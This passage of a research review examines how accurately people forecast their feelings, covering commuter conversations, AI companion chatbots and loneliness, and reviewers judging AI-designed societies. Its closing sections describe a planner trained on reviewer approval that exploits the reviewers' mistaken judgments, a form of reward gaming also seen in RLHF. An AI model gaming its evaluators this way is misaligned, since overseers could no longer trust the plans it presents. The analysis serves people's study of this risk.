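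She would also have to work out whom residents will compare themselves with. If the neighbouring region rejects the plan and its people become twice as rich, residents may feel poor even if incomes at home are equal. The plan might not mention that region, but residents will have relatives there to compare themselves with.

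## Strangers on a train and AI companions: when the predicted direction is wrong

In 1991, East Germans correctly predicted that their lives would become more satisfying, but they overestimated how much. Most forecasters in the earlier cases also got the direction right and the size wrong. The clearest exception was the healthy people who imagined life on dialysis. They expected unpleasant moods, but patients' moods were mostly pleasant.

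Many psychologists conclude from such results that people in general are good at predicting whether a feeling will be pleasant or unpleasant, and err mainly about how strong it will be and how long it will last. *Do We Know What We Enjoy?* (Villinger, Wahl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example that people can usually tell in advance whether eating sushi will be pleasant or disgusting. Wilson and Gilbert's evidence includes the dating game, in which every forecaster knew that winning would feel better than losing.

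Villinger and colleagues asked 73 adults in Germany to predict, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much they would enjoy their meals over the next two weeks. The participants then rated nearly 2,900 meals and snacks just after eating them. The average forecast was 79.9 and the average rating was 80.8. Single ratings differed from the forecast by about 16 points, but because meals vary, even someone who knew her own average exactly would have missed by nine or ten. Getting the direction right took little foresight, since most people enjoy most of their meals.

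Direction is easy to predict when the effect is large. Suppose a forecaster's errors follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of two points on a mood scale. She will wrongly expect an event to lower her mood about 2 percent of the time if it will actually raise it by four points, and about 31 percent of the time if it will raise it by one point. People who correctly predict that winning will feel good and losing will feel bad may therefore get the direction wrong much more often when the effect is smaller.

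### Talking to a stranger

Talking to a stranger on a train has a fairly small effect on a commuter's mood, and starting the conversation can be embarrassing. In *Mistakenly Seeking Solitude* (2014), Nicholas Epley and Juliana Schroeder asked some commuters in the Chicago area to talk to a stranger, some to sit alone and others to do what they normally did. According to Scientific American, those who talked enjoyed the journey most and those who sat alone enjoyed it least. A separate group that only predicted how they would feel expected talking to be by far the least enjoyable. The British Psychological Society notes that introverts and extraverts both enjoyed talking. It adds that regular commuters might avoid a first chat for fear of having to talk to the same person every day.

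The Chicago forecasters may not have been wrong about valence in the strict sense, because someone can expect both talking and solitude to be pleasant but talking to be less so. They were wrong about whether talking would make the journey better or worse than sitting alone, and decisions usually depend on that kind of comparison.

In *Hello, stranger?* (2021), Schroeder, Lyons and Epley repeated the experiment with 383 people commuting in and out of London. This time the same people predicted their mood and later reported it, on a scale from −3 to 3 where 0 meant a normal commute.

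| Instruction | Expected | Reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Talk to a stranger | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Sit alone | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Do the usual thing | 0.19 | 0.41 |

Talking again produced the best journeys, but the Londoners had expected it to. They slightly underestimated how good they would feel after talking, and they also underestimated how good they would feel after their usual journey. They expected talking to beat their usual journey by 0.54 points, and it did so by 0.48.

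About 11 percent of the people asked to talk dropped out before making a prediction, compared with 4 percent of those who could travel as usual. The people most afraid of talking may have left. But even if all the dropouts from the talking group had predicted −3, the average forecast for talking would have been about 0.3, still higher than the forecast for a usual journey but no longer higher than the one for sitting alone.

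Different instructions may also have contributed to the difference from Chicago. Schroeder and colleagues found that they had accidentally used an early draft in London, which had commuters imagine successfully having a conversation, while the Chicago commuters had imagined trying to have one. In a second experiment with 148 London commuters, those who imagined succeeding predicted a mood of 1.00, and those who imagined trying predicted 0.48. But even those who imagined trying did not expect talking to be worse than sitting alone, for which they predicted 0.22. The wording can therefore explain why the Chicago commuters expected less from talking, but not why they expected it to be the worst option.

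### Why trying seems worse than talking

People seem to worry more about whether anyone will want to talk than about the conversation itself. In the second London experiment, commuters guessed that only about 25 percent of other passengers would be willing to talk. Chicago Booth's *Nicholas Epley Partners With BBC to Replicate Groundbreaking Study* reports that participants in the original research guessed about 40 percent, but everyone they approached was willing. Participants presumably approached people who looked friendly, so the true share among all passengers is probably below 100 percent. Still, the Londoners who failed to have a conversation mostly wrote that they had found nobody to talk to, not that someone had turned them down.

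A commuter can be right about how a conversation feels and how a rebuff feels, and still be wrong about whether to try:

expected feeling = chance of a conversation × how it feels + chance of a rebuff × how it feels

Suppose a train passenger values a conversation with a stranger at 2 points and a rebuff at −1. If she thinks the chance of a conversation is 25 percent, she expects 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−1) = −0.25 and stays silent. If the chance is really 90 percent, the expected value is 1.7. She mispredicts how she will feel because she misjudges how likely a conversation is.

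Experience may correct this mistake. In another of Epley and Schroeder's experiments, taxi passengers who usually chatted with their drivers expected to enjoy the conversation, while passengers who rarely chatted expected to be happier keeping to themselves. Both groups enjoyed the ride more when they talked.

In a 2019 study that sampled people's moods during their days, Quoidbach and others found that people were less happy among strangers than they had been at the previous measurement. Schroeder and colleagues reply that many of these people may not have been talking to anyone, as in a doctor's waiting room. The experiments are better evidence about conversation because they assigned people to talk, but they provide little evidence about being stuck beside someone who won't stop talking.

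### The right valence but the wrong reaction

A forecast can correctly predict whether an experience will be pleasant or unpleasant and still mislead. The women who imagined Woodzicka and LaFrance's harassing job interview correctly expected it to be unpleasant, but they expected to feel anger rather than fear. Anger makes people want to object, while fear may make them want to get through the interview safely, which could explain why none of the women in the real interview refused to answer a question. The women in the real interview also thought a job was at stake, which may have been hard to feel for those only imagining it.

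Kerry Kawakami, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues found a similar gap in *Mispredicting Affective and Behavioral Responses to Racism* (2009). The participants, none of whom were black, each waited in a room with a black man and a white man who were working for the researchers. As the black man left, he lightly bumped the white man's knee. The white man then said nothing, made a racist remark or used a racial slur. Other people read about the scene or watched it on video and predicted how they would react.

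The forecasters expected a racist comment to upset them a great deal, but the people who actually heard one reported little distress. The participants then chose one of the two men as a partner for a task. About 17 percent of forecasters said they would choose the white man after a racist comment, while 63 percent of those who heard one chose him.

Some forecasters may have described how a decent person ought to react, and some people in the room may have hidden their discomfort. But people's choice of partner shows that the scene did not change their behaviour as forecasters expected. A reviewer might accept a plan partly because residents could refuse any order they found degrading. These two experiments give her reason to doubt that people would use that right as often as they say they would.

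### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

An AI companion is a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, tested whether people foresee how talking to one affects their loneliness. They assigned online participants to different 15-minute activities. Participants predicted beforehand how much lonelier and less connected the activity would make them feel, and afterward rated how much it had. Both ratings used a 100-point scale, with higher numbers meaning more loneliness.

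| Activity | Expected | Felt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Talking to a person | 36.3 | 32.9 |
| Talking to an AI companion | 43.6 | 34.5 |
| Watching YouTube | 45.1 | 36.8 |
| Doing nothing | 61.2 | 63.7 |

If the middle of the scale means no change, people on average expected the chatbot to make them slightly less lonely, so they got the direction right but underestimated the size of the effect. They also ranked the four activities in the right order. Their error about YouTube was nearly as large as their error about the chatbot, so low expectations of AI are probably not the whole explanation.

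About half of all the participants failed a comprehension question and were excluded, which left only 54 people in the chatbot group. The results held when De Freitas and colleagues put the excluded participants back in. The chatbot also ran on a version of GPT-3, which was much less capable than current models.

In a second experiment, participants talked with a GPT-4 chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week. A separate group predicted that each session would reduce their loneliness by an average of 4.4 points out of 100, which was roughly right, as the actual reduction was 5.9. De Freitas and colleagues report this as a significant underestimate, but their test seems to treat one person's seven daily ratings as if they came from seven people. The difference was not significant in their model that allowed for repeated ratings (p = 0.17), or on any single day.

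### Two weeks and longer

The week-long experiment shows that people felt less lonely after each session, but not that they became less lonely between sessions. Users' loneliness before each session averaged 36.6 points over the week, which seems to be about the same as that of people who never used the chatbot. The published version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), accordingly calls the reductions "momentary".

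Longer trials mostly suggest that the relief does not last. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 first-semester university students. Each day they texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive chatbot or wrote one sentence in a journal. Chatting with the bot left students in a less negative mood than journaling did, but after two weeks it had reduced their loneliness no more than journaling had. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, by around nine percent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

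That comparison may somewhat favour the human partners. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that students in the texting group had briefly met in person first, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. First-year students also have many chances to make friends. Dunn, the trial's senior author, suggests that AI companions could be more valuable to isolated people such as some elderly adults.

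*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared chatting to a companion chatbot with playing word games, each for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. It found no significant effect on loneliness or relationships. Chatbot users reported a stronger wish to connect with others after one and two weeks, but not after three.

In the largest trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Loneliness fell slightly on average, but every participant used a chatbot, so something else, such as the season, could have caused the fall. People who spent more time chatting ended up lonelier and saw less of other people, even after the researchers adjusted for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start.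 But the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, so people who were becoming lonelier may have turned to the chatbot more.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a longer study with more favourable results. Over six weeks, college students who used a wellness companion improved in emotional and general well-being compared with students who did not get the app. Well-being is broader than loneliness, though, and students may report feeling better partly because they expect an app to help.

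None of these longer trials seems to have asked users to predict how lonely they would be at the end. Ruo-Ning Li, the student trial's lead author, told UBC that the researchers had thought the chatbot might help as much as texting a random student, but that turned out to be wrong. Someone who correctly predicts that a chatbot will comfort her this evening could easily make the same mistake about next month.

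### Correct signs and a wrong verdict

Many outcomes have both good and bad effects. Someone may correctly tell which are good and which are bad, and still misjudge whether the outcome is good or bad overall because she exaggerates one side more than the other.

Suppose the end of paid work would give a resident free time worth 4 points of happiness but take away the company of colleagues, worth 3 points. The net effect is 4 − 3 = +1. If the reviewer exaggerates only the loss, by 50%, she predicts 4 − 4.5 = −0.5 and rejects a change that would make the resident happier. If she exaggerates both the gain and the loss by 50%, she predicts 6 − 4.5 = +1.5, which is too high but has the right sign.

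Exaggerating losses more than gains reverses the sign of the predicted net value only if the exaggeration factor for losses, divided by the factor for gains, exceeds the ratio of true gains to true losses. When true gains are worth 4, the limits are as follows.

| True losses | True net effect | Exaggeration of losses needed to reverse the sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +3 | more than 300% |
| 2 | +2 | more than 100% |
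| 3 | +1 | more than 33% |
| 3.8 | +0.2 | more than 5% |

People seem to exaggerate bad events more than good ones, as the break-up study suggests, and to overestimate the unpleasantness of an ordinary week more than its pleasures. Someone who does this would tend to reject mixed changes that are mildly good. A comfortable person who imagines only half the loss can make the opposite mistake. If a change brings gains worth 3 and losses worth 4, they will predict 3 − 2 = +1 and accept it, although the actual result is 3 − 4 = −1. This assumes that gains and losses can be added together, which may not be true when one spoils the other.

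### When to trust the predicted direction

People can probably trust their sense of whether an outcome will feel good or bad when it is simple, familiar and has a large effect. Almost everyone can predict, for example, that a week of toothache will be unpleasant. Their predictions are less reliable when an outcome mixes gains and losses, depends on how other people respond, or is unlike anything they have experienced.

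The evidence for this pattern is uneven. No study described here compared how often people got the direction wrong for simple, mixed, social and new outcomes. The case for distrusting forecasts of mixed outcomes rests mostly on the arithmetic, though the dialysis study fits it. The case for distrusting forecasts of social outcomes relies heavily on the Chicago commuters, and the Londoners did not make the same mistake.

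Novelty has the weakest support. People who imagined talking to an AI companion predicted the direction correctly, although about a third of those in the first experiment had never used a chatbot. In Christophe and Hansenne's study, people who had experienced an event more often did not forecast it more accurately. They also cite a meta-analysis in which familiarity made no difference to accuracy. But both results concern the size of the error, and someone can misjudge how much she will enjoy her tenth family dinner while correctly expecting to enjoy it. The taxi passengers are better evidence that experience helps people predict the direction, but they had chosen whether to talk to drivers, and those who did may have been more hopeful to begin with.

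## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Forecasters made mistakes in all eight cases, but not always in the same direction. The last column of the table rates the evidence that each error occurred; its cause is less certain in every case.

| Event | Who predicted, who reported | Direction of error | Likely cause | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Break-up, denied tenure | Students and assistant professors; mostly other people who had been through it | Too gloomy | Immune neglect | Moderate: few people in key groups |
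| Football game, life in California | Fans and students; sometimes the same people | Effect too large, good or bad | Focalism | Moderate: large California survey, small football studies |
| Election, exam | Voters and students; the same people | Effect on general mood too large, strength of reaction nearly right | Focalism, coping, misread questions | Strong for mood, disputed for reactions |
| Dialysis | Healthy people; matched patients | Far too gloomy | Overlooked adaptation | Fairly strong: moods recorded as they occurred, but only 49 pairs |
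| Snacks a week ahead | Office workers; the same people | Toward present hunger | Projection bias | Moderate: choices, not feelings |
| Student housing | First-year students; the same people | Difference between houses too large | Attention to what differs | Strong for the houses, mixed for distinction bias |
| German reunification | East Germans; the same people | Too hopeful at first | Economic shock, rising aspirations or comparison with the West | Strong for the error, weak for the cause |
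| Strangers on a train, AI companions | Commuters and online participants; often the same people | Benefit too small | Doubt that others want to talk (train), unclear for chatbots | Mixed: London did not repeat Chicago's result |

Researchers mostly picked these events because they expected forecasts to be wrong, so counting the rows is a poor way to estimate how often people exaggerate.

### What the forecasts share

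*Anticipated and experienced emotions in environmental risk perception* gives two conditions for an accurate forecast: imagining the event must affect someone's feelings in the same way as the event itself will, and the circumstances in which she imagines it must affect her in the same way as those in which she experiences it. The forecasts in these cases seldom met both conditions.

The forecasters had little information about the outcomes they were judging. The healthy people in Michigan read a description of a dialysis patient's life, and the Chicago commuters were only told to imagine talking to someone. People fill such gaps with general beliefs about what makes them happy, which Wilson and Gilbert call affective theories. Some of these beliefs are wrong. In one study Wilson and Gilbert describe, people thought their mood depended on how much they had slept the night before, but it did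 not.

The forecasters also judged the future by their present selves, as the office workers did when they chose next week's snacks just after lunch.

People concentrated on whatever was going to change, such as the weather or the building. The Harvard housing lottery shows how large the resulting error can be. On a seven-point scale, students expected to rate their happiness at 5.96 in a desirable house and 3.43 in an undesirable one. Wilson and Gilbert report that the averages a year later were 5.45 and 5.37, a gap of less than 0.1 points when students had expected about 2.5. Most of the error came from the undesirable houses, where forecasts were 1.9 points too low, compared with 0.5 points too high for the desirable ones.

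### Where they differ

In most of the cases, people expected a change to matter more than it did. But they underestimated how much conversations with strangers and chatbots would matter, and calm people underestimate the effects of hunger, pain or craving. Experiments by Buechel and colleagues suggest that a single habit, judging an event by its size or likelihood, can produce both errors.

Many of the forecasters who misjudged the size of an effect still ranked the options correctly. Students correctly predicted which houses they would like better, and the online participants correctly predicted that a chatbot would help less than a person. Some rankings were wrong, though. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022), a review written for charities and donors, cites a study in which people expected depression to be easier to adapt to than paraplegia, while research on adaptation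 suggests the opposite.

Some of the variation probably comes from attention. *Predicted and Remembered Emotion* notes that people are more accurate when they focus on the same thing while predicting an emotion as while experiencing it, for example, when they predict the peak of their reaction to an event.

### Why people don't notice their mistakes

Adults don't get better at predicting their feelings, even though they have been doing it all their lives. One explanation is that memory hides the error. Suppose a woman expects to rate her enjoyment of a holiday 80 out of 100, but rates it 60 at the time. If she later remembers her enjoyment as 75, or her forecast as 65, she will think she was nearly right.

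People do misremember how they felt. Wilson and Gilbert list five studies of pleasant events, including holidays and George W. Bush's victory in 2000, in which people later recalled more happiness than they had reported at the time. But they recalled less happiness than they had predicted, so they could still have noticed part of their forecasting error.

In *Why Don't We Learn to Accurately Forecast Feelings*, Meyvis, Ratner and Levav (2010) found that people also misremember their forecasts. The table shows three of their five studies. In the jellybean study, students predicted how much they would enjoy a moderately appealing flavour after eating their favourite flavour and after eating their least favourite. The figures are the difference between the two ratings, in millimetres on a line.

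| | Predicted | Experienced | Prediction as recalled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 fans of the losing Super Bowl team, happiness five days later (1–7) | 3.95 | 4.89 | 4.47 |
| 73 McCain supporters, happiness with the election result a week later (1–9) | 1.89 | 2.73 | 2.44 |
| 30 students, effect of the previous jellybean | 29.8 | 10.3 | 12.4 |

The McCain supporters answered a question about the election itself, so misreading the question cannot explain why they felt better than they had predicted. Levine and colleagues found no such error when they asked the same kind of question one to three days after the result. Perhaps people are better at predicting their first reaction to a defeat than how that reaction will fade over a week.

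Forgetting and the limits of the scale could also explain these three results. Someone who has forgotten her forecast may guess something less extreme, and the McCain supporters' average was already so close to the bottom of the scale that their memories could hardly err downward. An experiment with music provides some evidence that this is not the full explanation. In June 2008, 52 students recalled how happy they had expected in February to be if Barack Obama won the Democratic nomination. Those listening to cheerful Mozart recalled 6.75 out of 9, and those listening to sombre Mahler recalled 5.54. Present mood seems to affect the memory, although the result only just reached significance and nobody had recorded what the students thought in February.

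Meyvis and colleagues argue that misremembering a forecast can lead people to repeat the error when they face a similar event. People go back to the general belief that produced the first forecast, and they revise that belief only when they notice it has failed. The researchers accept that misremembering may do no harm when the next event is identical, since a woman who thinks she predicted 65 may then predict about 65 again.

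Their evidence for this step is weaker. Forty students predicted how an important purchase would affect their happiness at the end of the semester. The purchase made no measurable difference, and afterwards the students believed slightly less strongly that purchases affect happiness. Those who remembered their forecasts more accurately revised this belief more, but the relationship was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

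The jellybean study tested the idea directly by showing some students their original forecasts before they predicted the same effect for ice cream. These students cut the predicted effect by 31.8 points, compared with 11.9 points for students who saw no reminder. Part of that difference arose because the reminded students happened to start with higher forecasts, at about 41 compared with 30, as the published averages imply. But they also ended lower, at about 9 compared with 18, and their final forecast was close to the effect they had experienced with the jellybeans.

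In a third kind of memory error, people misremember how things were before the change. According to the Happier Lives Institute, kidney patients expected a transplant to raise their quality of life by about 25 points on a 100-point scale, but a year later they rated it only 15 points higher. They also remembered their lives before the operation as much worse than they had rated them at the time. That would make the gain seem larger than it was, and closer to what they had expected.

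### Learning too little from experience

People may mispredict their feelings even when they accurately remember a similar experience. In *Lessons from the past* (Wilson, Meyers and Gilbert, 2001), people who heard that they had done well on a test of social aptitude were less happy about it than they would have predicted. Wilson and Gilbert report that fifteen minutes later, these people predicted how they would feel after doing well on more such tests, and their forecasts were as high as those of people who had never received the good news. They presumably still remembered how they had felt, so it seems they didn't think to use that memory.

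People who were told they had done badly on a test then expected to feel less bad if they failed it again. But they had also decided that the test was unfair and trivial, and they expected failing a different test to feel as bad as everyone else expected. They had changed their view of one test, perhaps wrongly, without learning how well they cope with failure.

When people do consult the past, they may rely on unrepresentative memories. Morewedge, Gilbert and Wilson (2005) argue in *The least likely of times* that unusual events are the easiest to remember, so people base their forecasts on these events without realising that they are unusual. In a chapter called *Once Bitten*, Daniel Gilbert gives the example that most Americans know where they were on the morning of 11 September 2001 but not on the morning before.

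PsyBlog's *See How Easily You Can Avoid The Memory Bias* describes a study in which researchers asked 62 rail passengers to recall missing a train. Some described any one occasion, some the worst and some any three. The passengers asked for any one occasion described events as unpleasant as the ones described by passengers asked for the worst, but their forecasts of how they would feel if they missed a train that day were more negative than the other groups' forecasts. Jarrett (2005), in *Overestimating the impact of future events*, reports the same pattern for sports fans remembering a win. People who knew they were recalling an extreme case allowed for it, so the error came from mistaking such a case for a typical one.

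Most commuters have missed a train many times and could have recalled a dull occasion, but someone imagining a way of life that nobody has tried has no such memory. She may rely on the closest experience she remembers, such as a lockdown or a long summer without work, and she will probably recall its best or worst weeks.

### First-timers and experienced forecasters

If unfamiliarity makes forecasts worse, people who have been through an event should predict it better. The few comparisons don't support this. Learner drivers who had failed a test before were no better at forecasting their feelings about failing, and the meta-analysis that Christophe and Hansenne cite found that familiarity made no difference to accuracy. The kidney patients had experienced illness and, usually, good health, but still expected too much from a transplant.

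By contrast, experience seemed to help the students with a paraplegic friend and the taxi passengers who usually chatted, though neither group was randomly assigned that experience.

Dore (2016) found that people who had lived through the attacks of 11 September predicted their later feelings about them very accurately, drawing on both their current and their remembered feelings. Most studies in the field concern events that have not yet happened. Experience may not explain the accuracy, however, because the participants were predicting their feelings about one event, which people do fairly well anyway.

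It is also unclear whether people forecast their feelings more accurately as they age. Wilson and Gilbert describe a study in which people aged 20 to 91 estimated how long various events, from a relative's death to a cancelled party, would affect their happiness. The estimates rose slightly with age up to about 60 and then fell. Older people might have learned that feelings pass, but the study did not measure how long anyone's feelings lasted. Separate research on daily moods found that people over 60 did not recover from bad moods faster as they aged.

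A crude comparison between illnesses also counts against a strong effect of unfamiliarity. In a 2009 study by Walsh and Ayton that the Happier Lives Institute cites, people with chronic conditions such as asthma and diabetes rated their happiness at 5.9 out of 9, while healthy people expected 3.9. That error is 25 percent of the scale's length, close to the 27 percent error about dialysis, although far more people know someone with asthma than someone on dialysis. The scales and samples differ, and Walsh and Ayton's conditions included kidney disease, so this comparison could reveal only a large effect.

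### New to the forecaster, but not to everyone

The events in these cases were new to some people and familiar to others. The healthy people in Michigan had never been on dialysis, but they knew what a clinic was and could assume that their families, jobs and shops would still be there between sessions. A first conversation with an AI companion took only 15 minutes of an otherwise ordinary day.

Of these cases, German reunification comes closest to a change of society. East Germans were too optimistic about it, even though the society they were joining already existed next door and many of them had watched its television for years. Nobody has compared people's forecasts with their later feelings for a society without precedent.

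### Larger errors or less predictable ones

The existing evidence is consistent with two guesses about such a society. People may make the same errors they make now, only larger, or their errors may no longer have a consistent direction, with some forecasts far too pessimistic and others far too optimistic.

The dialysis case gives the first guess some support, since healthy people expected a larger gap in mood than patients did. The East Germans' average error also shrank as they got to know the new Germany, though an economic boom may have helped. A plausible mechanism is that someone who has never adapted to anything similar has more adaptation to overlook. The driving tests and the chronic illnesses are evidence against the guess.

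The best argument for the second guess is that a forecaster has to imagine more of an unfamiliar scene. Misconstruing the scene can lead people to either overestimate or underestimate their feelings, and Wilson and Gilbert think the same is true of errors from mistaken theories. Their example is a man who is sure that sad films don't move him, but then cries at the end of one.

Distance could even bias forecasts toward being too mild. Meyvis (2020) argues that people expect psychological distance to dull their feelings more than it does, because people absorbed in an experience pay little attention to how distant it is. The Happier Lives Institute describes a related finding, that people expect a cash prize to please them less if they will receive it later. However, most of the large errors that researchers have measured are exaggerations.

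The difference matters when correcting a forecast by making it less extreme. In the invented figures below, forecasts of a familiar event are too extreme by one point on average, and individual forecasts follow a bell curve around that average. The typical error is the root mean square error, which includes both the average exaggeration and the scatter.

| | Average exaggeration | Scatter (standard deviation) | Forecasts that exaggerate | Typical error | After toning down by one point |
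| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar event | 1 | 1 | 84% | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Unfamiliar, exaggeration doubles | 2 | 1 | 98% | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Unfamiliar, scatter triples | 1 | 3 | 63% | 3.2 | 3.0 |

Toning forecasts down removes more than a third of the error if unfamiliarity doubles the exaggeration in people's forecasts, but about 5 percent if it triples the scatter. In the second case, the correction also worsens forecasts that were already too mild.

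To find out which is closer to the truth, researchers would need people to forecast increasingly unfamiliar events and then live through them. Until then, a mixture seems most likely. In a strange society, people will presumably still get distracted and get used to things, so they should still exaggerate somewhat in their forecasts. But the more of the scene they have to imagine, the more their errors will depend on the details they happen to invent.

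## What the errors predict for reviewers of AI-designed worlds

Suppose an AI system proposes a plan that ends paid work, moves people into communities of about 150 and gives everyone an AI adviser. A panel of reviewers has to compare life under this plan with life today. No study has put people in this position, so the predictions here about reviewers are inferences from the eight cases and from experiments with AI advice.

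| Error | What reviewers would get wrong | Pushes them towards | How far the evidence carries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immune neglect | They miss the reasons residents will find for not wanting their jobs back | The present | Moderate for personal setbacks, none for a loss that everyone shares |
| Focalism | They picture the missing job and the adviser, and forget meals, illness and family | Either side | Moderate when the rest of life stays the same, which it would not here |
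| Overlooked adaptation | They judge the tenth year by the first month | Mostly the present | Fairly strong for illness, but Germans who lost their jobs recovered only partly |
| Empathy gap | In comfort and good company, they underrate boredom and loneliness | The plan | Moderate for states that last hours, untested for years |
| Distinction bias | They overrate differences of degree, such as a slightly larger home | Whichever side has the better number | Mixed |
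| Forgetting that everyone's life changes | They imagine losing their own job while their friends keep theirs | The present | Moderate: unemployment hurt British people less where it was common |
| Misjudging other people | They expect the neighbours to be unfriendly | The present | Weak: London commuters did not repeat the Chicago result |

More of the errors in the table favour the present than the plan, but nobody knows how large any of them would be in this case. If the communities turned out to be lonely, the empathy gap alone might outweigh all the others combined.

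The direction of reviewers' error is least certain for the end of paid work, the largest change in the plan. The dialysis study suggests that reviewers would be too gloomy about it, but Germans who stayed unemployed had been slightly too hopeful. A gloomy forecast would be about right if life without jobs feels like long-term unemployment, but probably too gloomy if it feels more like retirement.

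### Why described utopias put readers off

There is a little evidence about how people react to descriptions of whole societies. Holden Karnofsky, in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, reports that he collected visions of utopia, wrote some of his own and asked several hundred people to rate them. All of them averaged below 4 on a five-point scale.

He thinks such descriptions tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien. They sound dull because they leave out conflict and challenge, which give people satisfaction and help them form friendships. They sound homogeneous because a writer can hardly describe thousands of different lives, so everyone seems to live the same one. They sound alien because they lack many things that people value about their present lives but can't easily name.

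Karnofsky's main example, the novel *Walden Two*, resembles the plan. Residents of the novel's community work four hours a day on average, raise children communally and can turn to counsellors, who also supervise behaviour. Karnofsky writes that nearly every sentence of a summary sounds like an improvement on life today. Yet when he pictures living there, he sees fake smiles and half-hearted games of tennis.

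Focalism could explain part of this reaction, but the readers may also have been right. Nobody has measured how people feel in these societies, so low ratings do not show that the forecasts were wrong. Karnofsky argues that today's world would have sounded horrible to most people a thousand years ago, although it is probably much better than theirs. That is plausible, but no one can check it.

The description that scored best in Karnofsky's survey was mostly about freedom. People could do whatever they wanted as long as they did not interfere with anyone else, and everyone could afford what they wanted. It also said that everyone felt happy and fulfilled, so readers did not have to predict how people would feel. Karnofsky suggests that abstract descriptions are appealing because they let readers imagine keeping what they like about their own lives. If so, reviewers may prefer a vague plan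 to a detailed one even if both would lead to the same society.

### Ranking plans and accepting one

The panel might have to rank several plans, or decide whether to accept one in place of the present. Ranking requires only relative accuracy, so some errors affect acceptance but not ranking. To see which, we can define a plan's true value as how much happier its residents would be than people are today, so the present has a value of 0.

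| Pattern of error | Effect on ranking plans | Effect on accepting a plan over the present |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every plan looks worse by the same amount | None | Reviewers reject some good plans |
| Reviewers exaggerate gains and losses equally | None | None, unless they must weigh the benefit against a cost |
| Reviewers exaggerate losses more than gains | Favours plans that change little | Favours the present |
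| Each plan gets its own unrelated error | Scrambles the order | Reviewers accept some bad plans and reject some good ones |

The effect of a forecasting error depends partly on which plans reviewers are comparing. If every plan ends paid work, and reviewers exaggerate that loss by the same amount for each, the error cannot change how they rank the plans, but it could lead them to reject them all. If only one plan ends paid work, the same error would also lower that plan's rank.

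Exaggerating losses biases reviewers towards the status quo because they have to forecast life under a plan but already know life today. The present has its own miseries, but people have adapted to many of them. Suppose a bold plan brings gains worth 6 and losses worth 4, for a true value of +2, and a modest plan brings gains worth 2 and losses worth 1, for a true value of +1. If reviewers exaggerate losses by 60 percent, they score the bold plan at 6 − 6.4 = −0.4 and the modest one at 2 − 1.6 = +0.4. They rank the two plans in the wrong order and consider the better one worse than the present.

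This error can also lead reviewers to overrate a plan that mainly removes something bad. For example, they may exaggerate the misery of an illness they have never had, and so give too much credit to a plan that promises to cure it.

### The best-looking of a hundred plans

Generative models can easily produce many plans, so reviewers may see only the one that scored best. The forecast for that plan tends to be too favourable, even if the forecasts across all the plans are right on average.

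Suppose that the true values of 100 plans follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, where 0 is now the average plan, not the present. The reviewers' forecast for each plan is

forecast = true value + error

and the errors are independent of the true values and of one another, also with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The variances add up to 1 + 1 = 2, so the forecasts have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-looking plan scores about 1.41 × 2.51 = 3.5.

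True values and errors vary by the same amount, so on average they contribute equally to a high score. Of the plan's score of 3.5, about 1.8 is therefore true value and the rest is error. Decision analysts call this overestimate the optimizer's curse.

| Number of plans | Score of the best-looking plan | Its true value | True value of the best plan available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
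| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

The reviewers are still right to rank this plan first, because it is the best choice given their information, but they misjudge how it compares with the present. If life today is worth 2 on this scale, a score of 3.5 looks like a clear improvement, but the chosen plan would be worse than the present about six times in ten.

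Exaggerated losses would partly offset this. If they lowered every plan's score by 1, the best-looking plan would score 2.5, still above its true value of 1.8. So reviewers might underrate a plan they judge alone but overrate the one that looks best among many.

The figures apply to unrelated plans. A hundred plans from one AI model may be variations on a few ideas, which would make the effect smaller. The winner is also likely to be a plan whose losses are hard to imagine. If two plans would leave residents equally lonely, but only one description mentions their evenings, the other plan will probably score higher.

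### A planner trained to win approval

In that calculation, the errors arise by chance, but training could make them larger. Suppose developers repeatedly adjust a planner to produce plans that reviewers approve of. If reviewers overestimate how much residents would enjoy a weekly festival, the planner will produce plans with more festivals. Training rewards any change that raises the reviewers' score, whether it improves the plan or exploits a mistake in their judgment. This can happen without the planner knowing that the reviewers are mistaken or intending to deceive them.

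A description is also easier to change than the life it describes, so training may affect errors more than true values. If the standard deviation of the errors rises from 1 to 2, the best-looking of 100 plans scores 5.6 on average, of which 4.5 is error, and its average true value falls from 1.8 to 1.1.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about AI systems that do safety research. They argue that when training rewards human approval, the remaining mistakes are mostly ones human reviewers are least likely to catch, even if the AI is not scheming. Their argument is qualitative and concerns research results, which people can sometimes check later.

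An experiment with shopping chatbots shows something like this. Developers often train a chatbot to give answers that people rate highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that people usually rate advice before they know how it will turn out, so their ratings depend on a prediction that the advice itself can distort. The researchers compared this method with one in which raters first see a simulated outcome.

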